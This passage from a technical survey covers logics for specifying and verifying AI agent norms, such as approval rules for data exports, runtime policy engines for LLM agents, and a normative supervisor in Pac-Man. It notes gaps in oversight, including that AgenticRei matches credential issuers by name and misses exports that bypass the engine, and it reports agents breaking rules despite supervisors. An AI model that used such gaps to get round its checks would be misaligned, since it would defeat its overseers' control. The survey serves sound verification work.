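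The results were weaker in 24 random grid worlds where the agent didn't know the rewards in advance. The agent had to stay off certain cells with a probability above 0.75, but its average probability of doing so levelled off below that. A shield blocked forbidden moves during learning. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas kept the shield but trained the policy for reward alone, the agent's probability of complying without the shield fell below 0.2, so blocking its violations hadn't taught it to avoid them.

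The logic also handles contrary-to-duty obligations. In one check, the drone ought to head for a checkpoint, but if the wind pushes it north, it ought to return to the start. The checker computes the best policy from the state the drone is in after being pushed, so the second duty doesn't contradict the first. Rule 4 would work the same way, provided the values favour sending a notice after an unapproved export.

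The playground requirement fits the logic less well. By definition, the drone has a duty only if its optimal policy fulfils it, and the optimal policy flies over the playground. The drone therefore had no duty to avoid the playground, and the designers imposed one from outside. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) resolves this by distinguishing an explicit reward, which represents the mission, from an implicit one, which gives rise to the duties. Its algorithm starts from a policy that meets the requirement and improves the mission reward using only actions that keep the required probability. The algorithm guarantees only a local optimum. On a six-state grid with a hazard to avoid, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs, even with some random exploration.

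### Permissions, deadlines and unknown facts

Permissions become ambiguous when other agents affect the outcome. Shi describes a factory that may discharge any amount of a pollutant as long as the fish in the river survive. The fish die if the total discharge exceeds 100 grams a day, and another factory can discharge up to 60. The first factory's limit is 40 grams if the rule permits only amounts that ensure the fish survive, but 100 grams if it permits any amount that leaves survival possible. Likewise, "the agent may export as long as the record stays private" covers only the redacted file on the first reading, but both files on the second.

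Shi also distinguishes "every action with this effect is permitted" from "some permitted action has this effect", which gives four kinds of permission, none definable from the other three. Model checking takes time proportional to the product of the formula's size and the model's size, so the finer distinctions add little to the checking time.

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, add the temporal operators "next" and "until" and prove the resulting logic decidable. They label some of each agent's actions as allowed instead of rating histories, and Oᵢ φ is true if φ holds on every history in every allowed action of agent i.

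This affects how a specifier should write rule 4. After an unapproved export, Oᵢ F≤3 n would require each allowed action to guarantee the notice whatever the agent does later, so the agent would in effect have to notify at once. It is better to put the deadline outside the duty:

G(u → (n ∨ X n ∨ XX n ∨ XXX Oᵢ n)).

The agent can now wait, but if it hasn't sent the notice by the third step, it must send it then. The logic can also describe the power to change an agent's duties. If k is the manager who grants approvals, ◇[k] X ¬Oᵢ¬e means that k has a choice that guarantees the agent may export at the next step. This formula adds to Rule 5, which specifies what approval allows, by identifying who can give it.

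All these duties depend on what the agent does, but not on what it knows. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) derives duties from the agent's knowledge in Deontic Action Model Logic, where an agent ought to take the action with the highest average value over the situations it cannot rule out. In the miners' puzzle, which motivates the logic, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as a flood approaches, and nobody knows which shaft they are in. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. If each survivor counts equally, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither, although they know that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten.

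The disputed export has the same structure. Suppose a clean run without a notice is worth 10, a false alarm 8, a reported breach 6 and an unreported breach 0. An agent that doesn't know whether it had approval can expect an average of 7 if it sends the notice and 5 if it stays silent, so it ought to notify the officer. But the logic treats all open possibilities as equally likely, so it can't give more weight to the more reliable of the two records. It also excludes simultaneous actions by different agents, such as the choices of i and j.

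One of the published axioms is also mistaken. In this logic, Oᵢ(a|φ) means that i ought to take action a and that φ holds afterwards. The axiom for negation makes Oᵢ(a|¬φ) equivalent to "a is possible and Oᵢ(a|φ) is false". If a is possible but not a best action, both formulas are false by definition, but the axiom makes one of them true. A theorem prover that used this axiom could derive a duty to take the worst available action. Adding the condition "a is a best action" to the right-hand side fixes the axiom.

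In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026), duties persist by default, whereas in the dominance logic they can lapse. The situation calculus is a mostly first-order language for describing how actions change the world. The frame problem is how to avoid listing everything that each action leaves unchanged. The usual solution is to give each changeable fact one axiom, which lists what makes it true or false and otherwise leaves it as it was. Kalala and colleagues extend this solution to duties. In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it again, which remains until something explicitly ends it.

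An unapproved export could create a duty to notify in the same way. Since the language has variables, a specifier could also attach a separate duty to each export, which the propositional logics do not allow. However, "obligatory" still means true in all acceptable situations, as in SDL, so conflicting duties remain a problem.

### Values and rules

The rule "never export without approval" does not assign a value to anything, so to derive rule 2 from values, a specifier has to find numbers that make every unapproved export suboptimal. A duty derived this way can disappear when the numbers change, as the duty to keep the record private did when j became less likely to send files out, and the car's duty not to collide did when the weights changed. A specifier could keep adjusting the numbers until they yield the rule, but then the numbers add nothing to it. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge a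 circularity of this kind. If no step-by-step reward can express a duty, a specifier must first state in logic which histories are best and then assign utilities to them, which makes the utilities seem unnecessary.

The best reply is that STIT logic does not need values. Horty's theory first ranks outcomes to determine which choices are acceptable, then defines duties as whatever all acceptable choices guarantee. Shi points out that the second step doesn't depend on the first, and lets the designer mark the permitted actions directly. Rong and Ding do the same, and Kalala and colleagues derive duties from rules about actions. In such a logic, rule 2 marks unapproved exports as not allowed, much as a normative system marks forbidden transitions. STIT logic then determines what the agent's remaining choices guarantee when other agents act too.

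Values are still useful for an agent trained on a known reward, because a checker can show whether the reward implies the rule. This helps less with most LLM agents, because a company that licenses a model usually has no reward function that covers its customer records and no reason to assume the model maximises one.

Marking actions directly still leaves the specifier with decisions. If a manager can withdraw approval while an export is running, the specifier has to decide whether to forbid only exports that are certain to be unapproved or also those that might be. Shi's logic and Rong and Ding's logic both require at least one permitted action at every moment, so neither can treat rules 4 and 6 as both binding when the deadline arrives. The specifier has to decide beforehand which rule takes precedence.

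## Rules with exceptions and priorities

Once a specifier has decided whether rule 4 or rule 6 takes precedence, she has to express that decision in the specification. In the logics so far, this usually means rewriting one rule to exclude the cases covered by the other. Written policies rarely work like that. They state a general rule, add exceptions, and sometimes add exceptions to the exceptions, often in separate documents by different people. A company might ban exports of customer data, allow them with approval, suspend all approvals during a lawsuit, and still send data to a court that orders it. Whoever wrote the ban could not foresee all these later changes, so could not have written them into the original rule. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) likewise observes that a new norm can override or invalidate earlier ones.

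In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The new premise can only rule out models of the existing premises, so whatever was true in all of them is still true in those that remain. This property is called monotonicity. If a rulebook entails that an export is forbidden, it still does after someone adds an approval and a rule that approval makes exports permissible, which leaves the specifier with a contradiction. She can avoid it by writing each exception into the ban, as rule 2 does with the words "without approval". For the company above, the ban would apply if there is no court order and there is either a lawsuit or no approval. She would have to edit that condition again for every further exception.

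### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic keeps the rules unchanged and adds priorities between them. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses a propositional version with three kinds of rules.

| Kind | Sign | Effect when its conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | → | The conclusion follows without exception |
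| Defeasible rule | ⇒ | The conclusion follows unless an opposing rule prevents it |
| Defeater | ⇝ | No conclusion follows, but the rule can block the opposite one |

A subscript O marks rules about duties, so u ⇒O n supports On when u holds. The superiority relation r > s means that r prevails over s when both apply. A rule's conclusion is always a single letter or its negation, so no duty containing "or" can be derived. This avoids Ross's paradox, but, as in DeoTEL, a specifier cannot leave the agent a choice between two notices.

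To derive Op, a theorem prover proceeds as follows.

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for p whose conditions all hold.
2. List every rule for ¬p, including defeaters.
3. Check that each of these attacking rules fails, either because one of its conditions does not hold or because an applicable rule for p is superior to it.

If any attacking rule survives step 3, the derivation fails. The superior rule need not be the rule found in step 1.

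Rules 2 and 5 can now take the form of a ban and an exception:

- r2: ⇒O ¬e
- r5: w ⇝O e

Without approval, r5 does not apply and the prover derives O¬e. With approval, r5 attacks r2 and no rule is superior to r5, so the prohibition lapses. Suspending approvals during a lawsuit would require adding one rule and one priority, without changing r2 or r5.

If we ignore the deadline again, rules 4 and 6 become r4: u ⇒O n and r6: u ⇒O ¬n. After an unapproved export, the result depends on the priority between these two rules.

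| Stated priority | On | O¬n | The agent's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails, because r6 survives | Fails, because r4 survives | None |
| r4 > r6 | Derived | Fails | Notify the officer |
| r6 > r4 | Fails | Derived | Do not notify her |

No row produces a contradiction, so the logic does not derive arbitrary conclusions. But without a priority, the two duties cancel each other. The agent has a weak permission either to notify or to stay silent, and a checker that looks only for breaches of derived duties would accept both. Rules 4 and 6 were meant to restrict what the agent does after a breach, but together they leave it free to do either. A tool should report this case as an unresolved conflict.

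Chisholm's paradox causes no trouble. The example here uses r2, r4 and rule 3, written as ¬u ⇒O ¬n, and leaves out rule 6. After an unapproved export, the condition of rule 3 is false, so the prover derives O¬e from r2 and On from r4. The violated duty O¬e stays in the results alongside the fact e. An auditor needs to see that duty, and constrained input/output logic leaves it out.

Suppose the approval is disputed, with one record supporting w and the other ¬w, each through a defeasible rule, and neither rule has priority. The prover then derives neither w nor ¬w. Without w, r5 does not apply, so the ban remains in force and the export counts as a breach. But r4 does not apply either, because it requires u, which includes ¬w, so the agent has no duty to report the breach. The logic allows a rule's conditions to include duties, so the specifier can repair this by making the breach the condition: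 e, O¬e ⇒O n. The agent must then notify the officer unless it can establish that it had approval.

A prover can compute all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the theory. This takes far less computation than constrained output or DeoTEL because this version uses a restricted language, with no variables for customers or approvals and no operator for deadlines.

### Norms as constraints

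Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, replace the deontic operators with constraints in answer set programming (ASP). An ASP program produces answer sets, each of which describes a possible world. It has the same two negations as DeoTEL, written here as -p (p is known to be false) and "not p". An obligation Op becomes a constraint that discards every answer set without p. To let a condition c override it, the specifier writes

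c :- not p, not c

where ":-" means "if". When neither p nor c holds, this line would make c true precisely because c is not, so no such answer set can exist. When another rule establishes c, the constraint lapses.

Gupta and colleagues claim that this approach resolves the decades-old paradoxes of deontic logic simply and elegantly. It does work for genuine exceptions. In Horty's example, being served asparagus overrides the ban on eating with your fingers. This doesn't imply that nobody ought to serve you asparagus, whereas an ordering of worlds would.

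For violated duties, the claim fails. Their encoding of Chisholm's case lets the duty to help the neighbours lapse when Jones doesn't go, so the violation itself serves as the exception. In the same style, the customer-data rules become:

| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | u :- not -u, not u |
| 3 | :- -u, not -n |
| 4 | :- u, not n |

Given the fact `u` (an unapproved export), the only answer set contains `u` and `n` (a notice), so the agent notifies the officer as it should. If the program leaves `u` and `n` open, there are two answer sets, one with both an unapproved export and a notice and one with neither. The encoding doesn't rank the second above the first. The constraint for rule 2 discards only answer sets that leave `u` undetermined. The opposite rule, which would require unapproved exports, would become `-u :- not u, not -u` and discard the same sets. The encoding therefore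 avoids the contradiction by no longer prohibiting unapproved exports.

Two other translations also lose information. O(q → p) and q → Op become the same constraint, although the difference between them is central to Chisholm's paradox. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and say the difference lies in the world where q is evaluated, but the constraint does not record which world that is. The translation of permission is worse, because Pp becomes a constraint that discards every answer set containing -p. Rule 5 therefore excludes any world in which the agent holds approval and definitely does not export. An agent that had approval but no reason to export would break the specification.

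*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses weak constraints, which an answer set may violate for a penalty. A specifier can penalize unapproved exports, which ranks the clean run above the reported breach and keeps rule 2 in force after a violation.

### AgenticRei

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a system for LLM agents that also has priorities between rules. Its checks on each tool call and each message to another agent run outside the language model.

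1. The system reduces the proposed action to a triple of who acts, what the action is and which resource it affects. It discards any credentials from issuers that the policy does not trust.
2. A policy engine finds the rules that apply and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny", along with any duties that come with a permission.
3. The surrounding software runs or blocks the action. If the engine crashes or times out, the action is blocked.

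The policy language Rei has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. A permission can come with an obligation. For example, an agent may install software on a managed machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. In a banking example, a payments agent that makes an approved high-value payment must file a report with the authorities, and a dispensation waives the report if the other party is legally exempt.

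The data-export policy is close to rules 2 and 5. It bans exporting regulated datasets, permits exporting them with a credential from a named compliance authority, and states that the permission has priority over the ban. The policy is default-deny.

| Request | Rules that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated data, credential from the named authority | Ban and permission | Permit, because of the priority |
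| Regulated data, no credential | Ban | Prohibit |
| Regulated data, credential from another issuer | Ban | Prohibit |
| Unregulated data | None | Default-deny |

The result in the last row is almost certainly unintended. The permission covers only regulated datasets, so unless another policy applies, an agent with a credential can export sensitive data but not harmless data. Because of the default, the engine would also allow and block the same requests without the ban and the priority. They would matter if another policy gave agents a general permission to export.

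Joshi and colleagues argue that widely used policy engines cannot express this policy. They discuss Cedar, in which a prohibition always overrides a permission, and Rego, the language of the engine Open Policy Agent. Their claim is too strong if it concerns only the decisions an engine reaches. In an engine like Cedar, a specifier can add the condition "unless the credential comes from the compliance authority" to the ban and get the same decision on every request in the table. However, she loses the separate priority, which an auditor can inspect and a higher authority can change, and she has to edit the ban whenever somebody adds an exception. This is a real drawback in a large organisation, but it concerns maintenance more than expressive power.

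Joshi and colleagues' argument about obligations is better. An engine that only allows or denies a request cannot express a duty that follows from allowing it. They concede that a policy author can write a separate rule in Rego or Cedar that checks for an earlier logging event, but they call this a workaround. They support the comparison with examples and did not test the other engines.

Rule 4 does not fit AgenticRei's pattern, because the rule's duty arises from a forbidden action, while the duties in the examples all arise from permitted ones. If the engine blocks every unapproved export, rule 4 is never needed. If data leave by a route that bypasses the engine, the engine receives no request and registers no duty, even though this is when the officer should be told.

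In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including the search for attached duties. The query took under a millisecond, and communication between programs took the rest. This is fast enough to check every tool call. However, the system is a prototype and has not yet been integrated with production agent frameworks. It simulates credential checks by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a cryptographic signature, so it could not detect a forged credential. It reliably registers duties and raises an alarm when a deadline passes, but it does not force the agent to perform them.

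### Authority levels

A specifier can also rank rules by their source instead of stating a priority for each pair. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The versions published in late 2025 have five levels: root rules, which nobody can override, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines, which serve as defaults. In the notation above, r > s whenever r comes from a higher level than s. This order cannot contain a cycle, and it settles many conflicts. If a user asks the customer-data agent for another customer's record and the developer has forbidden such disclosures, the developer's rule prevails.

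The levels do not resolve the conflict between rules 4 and 6, because the company that deploys the agent wrote both and they sit at the same level. Neither rule is superior, so the prover derives neither duty. Favouring the later instruction can settle a conflict between two messages, but not between two rules in one policy. The Model Spec has this gap too, since researchers have reported inconsistencies among its principles. Unless someone resolves each conflict within a level, the agent will choose.

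Strict orders cause a different problem when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of collision, so the car never leaves the garage if staying there carries no risk. No improvement in passenger service can outweigh even a tiny increase in the risk of collision.

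### A supervisor that plays Pac-Man

Most of the experimental evidence on defeasible deontic logic in learning agents comes from the arcade game Pac-Man. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor for an agent that has learned to maximise its score. At each move, the supervisor translates the positions in the maze into facts and passes these and the norms to SPINdle, a theorem prover for the logic. It then removes the forbidden moves, and the agent picks the best of those that remain.

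The main norm forbids eating ghosts, which the agent can do after eating a "power pellet" that makes them vulnerable. SPINdle cannot apply this norm directly, because the agent's only actions are to stop or to move in one of four directions. So the supervisor adds rules about what counts as eating a ghost. If a vulnerable ghost could enter the cell to the north, these rules turn the ban on eating it into a ban on moving north.

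Neufeld and colleagues ran 1,000 games in 2022 under each of several sets of norms.

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and enter no power-pellet cell | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

The agent won almost as often with the ban, and its score fell mostly because it no longer earned 200 points for each ghost. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average. In the bottom row, the agent often got stuck because it had learned to play without the supervisor. It kept preferring a blocked move, and its second choice was sometimes to stand still.

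The agent still ate about 43 ghosts in the 1,000 games under the full ban. In 2021, the team had seen none eaten in 100 games with the same norm and a less thoroughly trained agent, so a short test without violations establishes little. The team examined the supervisor's logs and then proved that the agent has no lawful move only when it is caught between two vulnerable ghosts or when one blocks its exit from a dead end. In these positions, the supervisor scores each move by the number of norms it satisfies minus the number it violates, and recommends the moves with the highest score. This score depends on how the specifier writes the norms, because splitting one into two equivalent norms doubles its weight.

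In an early test of the ban on eating blue ghosts, one violation resulted from a move that no norm forbade. The agent and a blue ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost was not yet vulnerable when the supervisor checked the move, but the game made it vulnerable before resolving the collision, and the agent ate it.

One exception also unexpectedly increased violations. It let the agent eat as many ghosts as it liked once it had broken the ban. Over 1,000 games, the agent broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the increase to learning, since the permission made violations more rewarding and so led the agent into more positions where it could not avoid one. They suggest withholding rewards for violations. A contrary-to-duty obligation worked better. When they added the rule that the agent must stand still if it eats a ghost, the supervisor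 recommended standing still in a position where the ban alone had allowed other moves.

Later work moves the norms into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor during both training and play. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) instead subtracts points for each violation. The 2026 experiments extend this method to neural networks. Each norm has an LTLf formula that describes its violation and a penalty that the team finds by trial and error. In a smaller maze where ghosts are harder to avoid, agents trained with a penalty for eating ghosts broke the ban fewer than 0.01 times per game, compared with about 3.7 times for agents trained on the game's score alone.

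The team also tested a direct conflict, in which a higher-priority norm required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100 while the ban on eating ghosts remained in force. With the learning algorithm PPO, the agent missed the deadline in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the minimum that the higher norm requires. With another algorithm, DQN, it missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. A stated priority such as r4 > r6 always gives the same conclusion from the same facts, whereas the result of using penalties depends on how well the agent learns. However, penalties allow trade-offs. In a related test, moving them closer to a strict order slightly improved compliance with the highest norm but caused many more violations of the lower one.

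### What a checker can establish

A tool can check a defeasible rule base for consistency and unresolved conflicts before an agent uses it. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the rule base is consistent if its priorities contain no cycle and its facts and strict rules alone do not conflict. A tool can also search for opposing rules whose conditions can hold at the same time and that have no priority between them. In a propositional rule base, this search is a series of SAT queries, and it would immediately find r4 and r6. Joshi and colleagues admit that Rei lacks such a check.

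A tool can also check behaviour if it has a model of what the agent may do. Governatori describes one such tool, Regorous, in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*. It generates the traces of a business process, computes the duties in force at each step with SPINdle, and accepts a trace if every duty is fulfilled or its violation is compensated. Rules 2 and 4 can form a chain in which the notice compensates for the unapproved export. Checking that all traces comply is coNP-complete, but Governatori reports that this caused little difficulty in pilot projects in banking, insurance, telecommunications and building. But Regorous follows each loop only once, so it could miss a breach that occurs only on a later pass, such as a second export under an approval that covered one.

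These checks cannot show that the priorities are right. The rule base is consistent whether r4 > r6 or r6 > r4, and only someone who knows what the company owes the officer can choose between them. The checks also do not cover facts that the rules do not mention, as in the example of the ghost in the power pellet's cell.

The specifier also has to recheck results about a defeasible rule base after every change to the rules. Adding premises never invalidates a classical proof, but one new defeater can block a defeasible conclusion that an earlier check relied on. Rechecking a single set of facts takes milliseconds. A guarantee for all situations has to cover every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new propositional variable.

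## Logics of knowledge, belief and self-trust

The conclusions of a defeasible rule depend on which facts the agent has. The repaired version of rule 4 required the agent to notify the officer unless it could establish that it had approval, and that condition concerns the agent's information as well as its actions. The agent's information also matters for rule 2, because the formula G ¬u allows an agent to export on a guess that approval is held, as long as the guess is right. "Export only if the agent knows that approval is held" rules this out. Formalizing this version requires an operator for knowledge, which epistemic logic supplies. Doxastic logic supplies one for belief.

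### Possible worlds for knowledge and belief

The usual model for a computer system with several agents is an interpreted system. Each agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it, and a global state combines the local states of all the agents and their environment. Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005), in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*, use this clause for "agent i knows that φ":

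- M, s ⊨ Kᵢ φ exactly when φ is true at every reachable global state in which i has the same local state as at s.

Suppose a manager can withdraw an approval, and the message takes one step to reach the customer-data agent.

| Global state | Agent's local state | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| A | "approved" | held |
| B | "approved" | withdrawn, message on its way |
| C | "withdrawn" | withdrawn |

At A the agent holds approval, but it doesn't know this, because its local state is the same at B. The formula G(e → Kᵢ w) therefore forbids an export at A, while G ¬u allows it. If the company decides that a withdrawal takes effect only when the agent receives it, B is no longer possible and the agent knows w at A.

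"Has the same local state as" is an equivalence relation, so knowledge obeys three principles in addition to distribution (the principle called K in the table for SDL). Whatever an agent knows is true, it knows what it knows, and it knows what it doesn't know. Logicians call this system S5. Belief needs a different system, because people and programs believe false things. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives KD45 as the standard one. It keeps the two principles about an agent's view of its own mind and replaces truth with axiom D:

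Bᵢ φ → ¬Bᵢ ¬φ.

Bᵢ φ is true when φ holds in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs, which need not include the actual world. Axiom D requires at least one compatible world. If the agent believed both w and ¬w, there would be none, because no world satisfies both. Axiom D therefore requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent, just as it required duties to be consistent in SDL. If an agent copies both records of the disputed export into its beliefs, those beliefs have no model in KD45. Without axiom D they have one, but in that model the agent believes every statement, which is explosion again.

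### Logical omniscience

An agent in these logics knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, however long the proof, a property called logical omniscience. If ψ follows logically from φ, then φ → ψ is a logical truth, and both systems have a rule (necessitation) by which the agent knows or believes every logical truth. By distribution, if the agent knows φ, it also knows ψ. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded epistemic logic, made logical omniscience more plausible by reading Kᵢ φ as "i could come to know φ from what it knows now".

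That reading is still a poor description of a language model. The closest thing to a local state in such a model is the text in its context window, so in this semantics it knows whatever must be true given that text. But a model can break a procedure in its prompt, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often did in the tests of ContrAgent. A language model may also accept a sentence and reject a logically equivalent one. No possible-worlds model can represent this, because equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds.

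Results about ignorance are more reliable than results about knowledge. If the agent's context is compatible with both w and ¬w, no model can work out which is true from that context, and any model that exported would be guessing. If the context settles w, a proof of Kᵢ w shows only that the information was available, not that the model used it.

### Knowing something if others behave correctly

The customer-data agent learns about approvals from other components, and any of them may be faulty. If the approval service could ever confirm an approval that nobody gave, the agent would never know w from a confirmation alone, and G(e → Kᵢ w) would forbid every export. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, offer a weaker operator for such cases. They divide each agent's local states into allowed ("green") and disallowed ("red") ones, and define two operators:

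- Oᵢ φ is true when φ holds at every reachable global state in which i is in a green local state;
- Kᵢʲ φ is true at s when φ holds at every reachable global state in which i has the same local state as at s and j is in a green one.

Oᵢ φ means that φ holds in all of agent i's green states, which are those where i functions correctly. Despite the letter O, it doesn't mean that φ is obligatory. Axiom D holds for Oᵢ because every agent has at least one green state, but the specifications of two different agents may still conflict. Kᵢʲ φ means that i knows φ on the assumption that j is functioning correctly. It is equivalent to Kᵢ(greenⱼ → φ), where the letter greenⱼ is true when j is in a green state and is the negation of Anderson's violation flag. A tool that handles ordinary knowledge therefore needs only one extra letter per agent to express Kᵢʲ.

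Their main example is the bit transmission problem. A sender, s, wants to pass a bit (0 or 1) to a receiver, r, over a channel that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until the bit arrives and then sends acknowledgements. The protocol should guarantee that once an acknowledgement has arrived, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit:

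AG(ack → Kₛ(Kᵣ(bit = 0) ∨ Kᵣ(bit = 1))).

*The bit transmission problem revisited* (Lomuscio and Sergot, 2002) adds faults to the receiver. The table shows whether the formula holds as written, and whether it holds with Kₛʳ in place of Kₛ.

| Receiver | With Kₛ | With Kₛʳ |
|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | yes | yes |
| May fail to acknowledge a bit it has received | yes | yes |
| May acknowledge a bit it has not received | no | yes |

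A missing acknowledgement doesn't affect the formula, which covers only runs in which an acknowledgement arrives. A false acknowledgement makes the formula fail, because the sender's local state is then "0, acknowledged" whether or not the receiver has the bit. A receiver that has sent a false acknowledgement is in a red state, so Kₛʳ excludes those cases.

The "yes" in the bottom right corner is a weaker result than it seems. The formula remains true even if the sender stops transmitting after a false acknowledgement and the bit never arrives. If the sender's local state revealed that the receiver was faulty, no global state would meet both conditions in the definition, and Kₛʳ φ would be true for every φ. Someone must therefore check the assumption separately. Lomuscio and Sergot also add a controller that blocks false acknowledgements. The sender then knows that the receiver has the bit,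 provided that the controller works, and a designer can keep a controller small enough to inspect.

For the customer-data agent, the confirmation from the approval service, j, corresponds to the acknowledgement. Under G(e → Kᵢʲ w), the agent may export once it has a confirmation that a correctly working service would send only if approval were held. If the service errs and an unapproved export follows, the agent has broken rule 2 but kept this rule, so an auditor knows to look at the service.

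### How MCMAS checks knowledge

MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, supports both kinds of knowledge.

1. The designer lists each agent's local states, marks the red ones, and states which actions the agent may take in each state and how the state then changes.
2. The tool computes all reachable global states. It stores them as a compact decision graph instead of a list.
3. To evaluate Kᵢ φ, it finds the states where φ is false, adds every state that i cannot distinguish from one of these, and keeps the rest. For Kᵢʲ φ, it starts only from the states where φ is false and j is green.
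4. The formula holds in the model if the states kept include every reachable one.

Raimondi and Lomuscio confirmed the results for both faulty receivers in about 0.05 seconds each. The version without faults has 18 reachable states. In that version, the sender also eventually comes to know that the receiver knows the bit, but only if the designer assumes that the channel works in both directions infinitely often.

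Checking larger examples takes much longer. The dining cryptographers protocol lets a group of diners find out whether one of them paid the bill, without revealing which one. Checking it on an early-2000s computer took 1.2 seconds for three diners, 649 seconds for seven and 9,644 seconds for eight. The time jumped at eight because the software failed to find a compact decision graph. Rule 6 is a practical counterpart to the protocol. If d is the data-protection officer, requiring ¬K_d u after an unapproved export would forbid the agent from reporting the breach or revealing it indirectly.

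A specifier might also write the knowledge test into the agent's program, as in "if you know that approval is held, export". *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) treats the bit transmission problem this way, letting the sender make progress only while it doesn't know that the receiver knows the bit. Such programs are circular, because what the agent knows depends on which states are reachable, and that depends on what the agent does when it knows something. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* warns that naive uses can lead to counterintuitive behaviour. It is safer to give the agent an ordinary test, such as "the register returned a valid approval at this step", and have a model checker confirm that the agent knows w whenever the test succeeds. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) uses the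 model checker MCK to develop implementations along these lines.

### Agents with explicit beliefs

In an interpreted system, the designer ascribes knowledge to an agent from outside. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent instead stores its beliefs as data. Its program also contains goals, plans, and rules for selecting a plan based on its current beliefs and goals. Its intentions are the plans it has committed itself to. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verify agents written in GWENDOLEN, a BDI programming language, with a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run, so there is no separate model of the decision-making that might differ from the software. The check happens beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

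The properties combine temporal operators with operators for belief, goals and intentions. For rule 2, a designer can check G(e → Bᵢ w), where Bᵢ w means that the agent's stored beliefs include w or that its program derives w from them. The agent is therefore not logically omniscient, and its beliefs need not satisfy axiom D.

Suppose the program adds the belief w when an approval arrives but has no rule that deletes it when the manager withdraws the approval. G(e → Bᵢ w) still passes, because the agent keeps believing w. A second property, G(m → X ¬Bᵢ w), where m means that the agent receives the withdrawal, exposes the error. A designer therefore has to check how the agent forms its beliefs as well as how it acts on them.

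Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied the method to ethical choices in a 2016 study of an unmanned aircraft. Their agent, Ethan, takes over in exceptional circumstances, when it may have to rely on an unverified planner. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the planner supplies several plans and lists the ethical principles each would violate, for example by causing a certain kind of collision or breaking the Rules of the Air. Ethan then ranks the plans by an ethical policy. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines such a policy as a finite set of principles, ordered by gravity, with ties allowed. The agent prefers plans that violate fewer and less grave principles. In one scenario, landing in a field with overhead power lines would violate the gravest of four principles, because it might damage critical infrastructure.

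Model checking established that Ethan chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the other available plans were worse. This is more useful than a proof that the aircraft never violates a principle, which would fail whenever every plan violates one. Rules 4 and 6 can likewise leave the customer-data agent with only plans that violate a rule. But the proof assumes that the planner's notes are correct and complete. If the planner overlooks the power lines, Ethan may choose the field, and the verified property still holds.

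The method works because the agent's beliefs and its reasons for choosing a plan are explicit in the program. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends that symbolic components, such as BDI agents, make a system's executive decisions. A language model has no list of beliefs that a checker could read. Asking the model whether it believes w produces another output, which the model's next action may contradict.

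A designer can still apply the method to an agent built on a language model by moving the decision out of the model. The language model proposes an export, and a small program stores the approvals it has read from a trusted register and decides whether to carry it out. AJPF or a similar tool could then verify that this program never exports unless it has w among its beliefs. Such a proof holds whatever the language model proposes. It doesn't cover the model's reasons for proposing the export, so a requirement about the model's own reasoning, such as "never consider a customer's ethnicity", cannot be verified this way.

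### Löb's theorem

In all these cases, someone outside the agent does the checking. Suppose instead that the customer-data agent may replace itself with a new version if it can prove that the new version will keep the rules. The new version, too, will take only actions it can prove are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents of this kind in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A theorem that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s prevents the old version from simply reasoning that whatever the new one proves is true.

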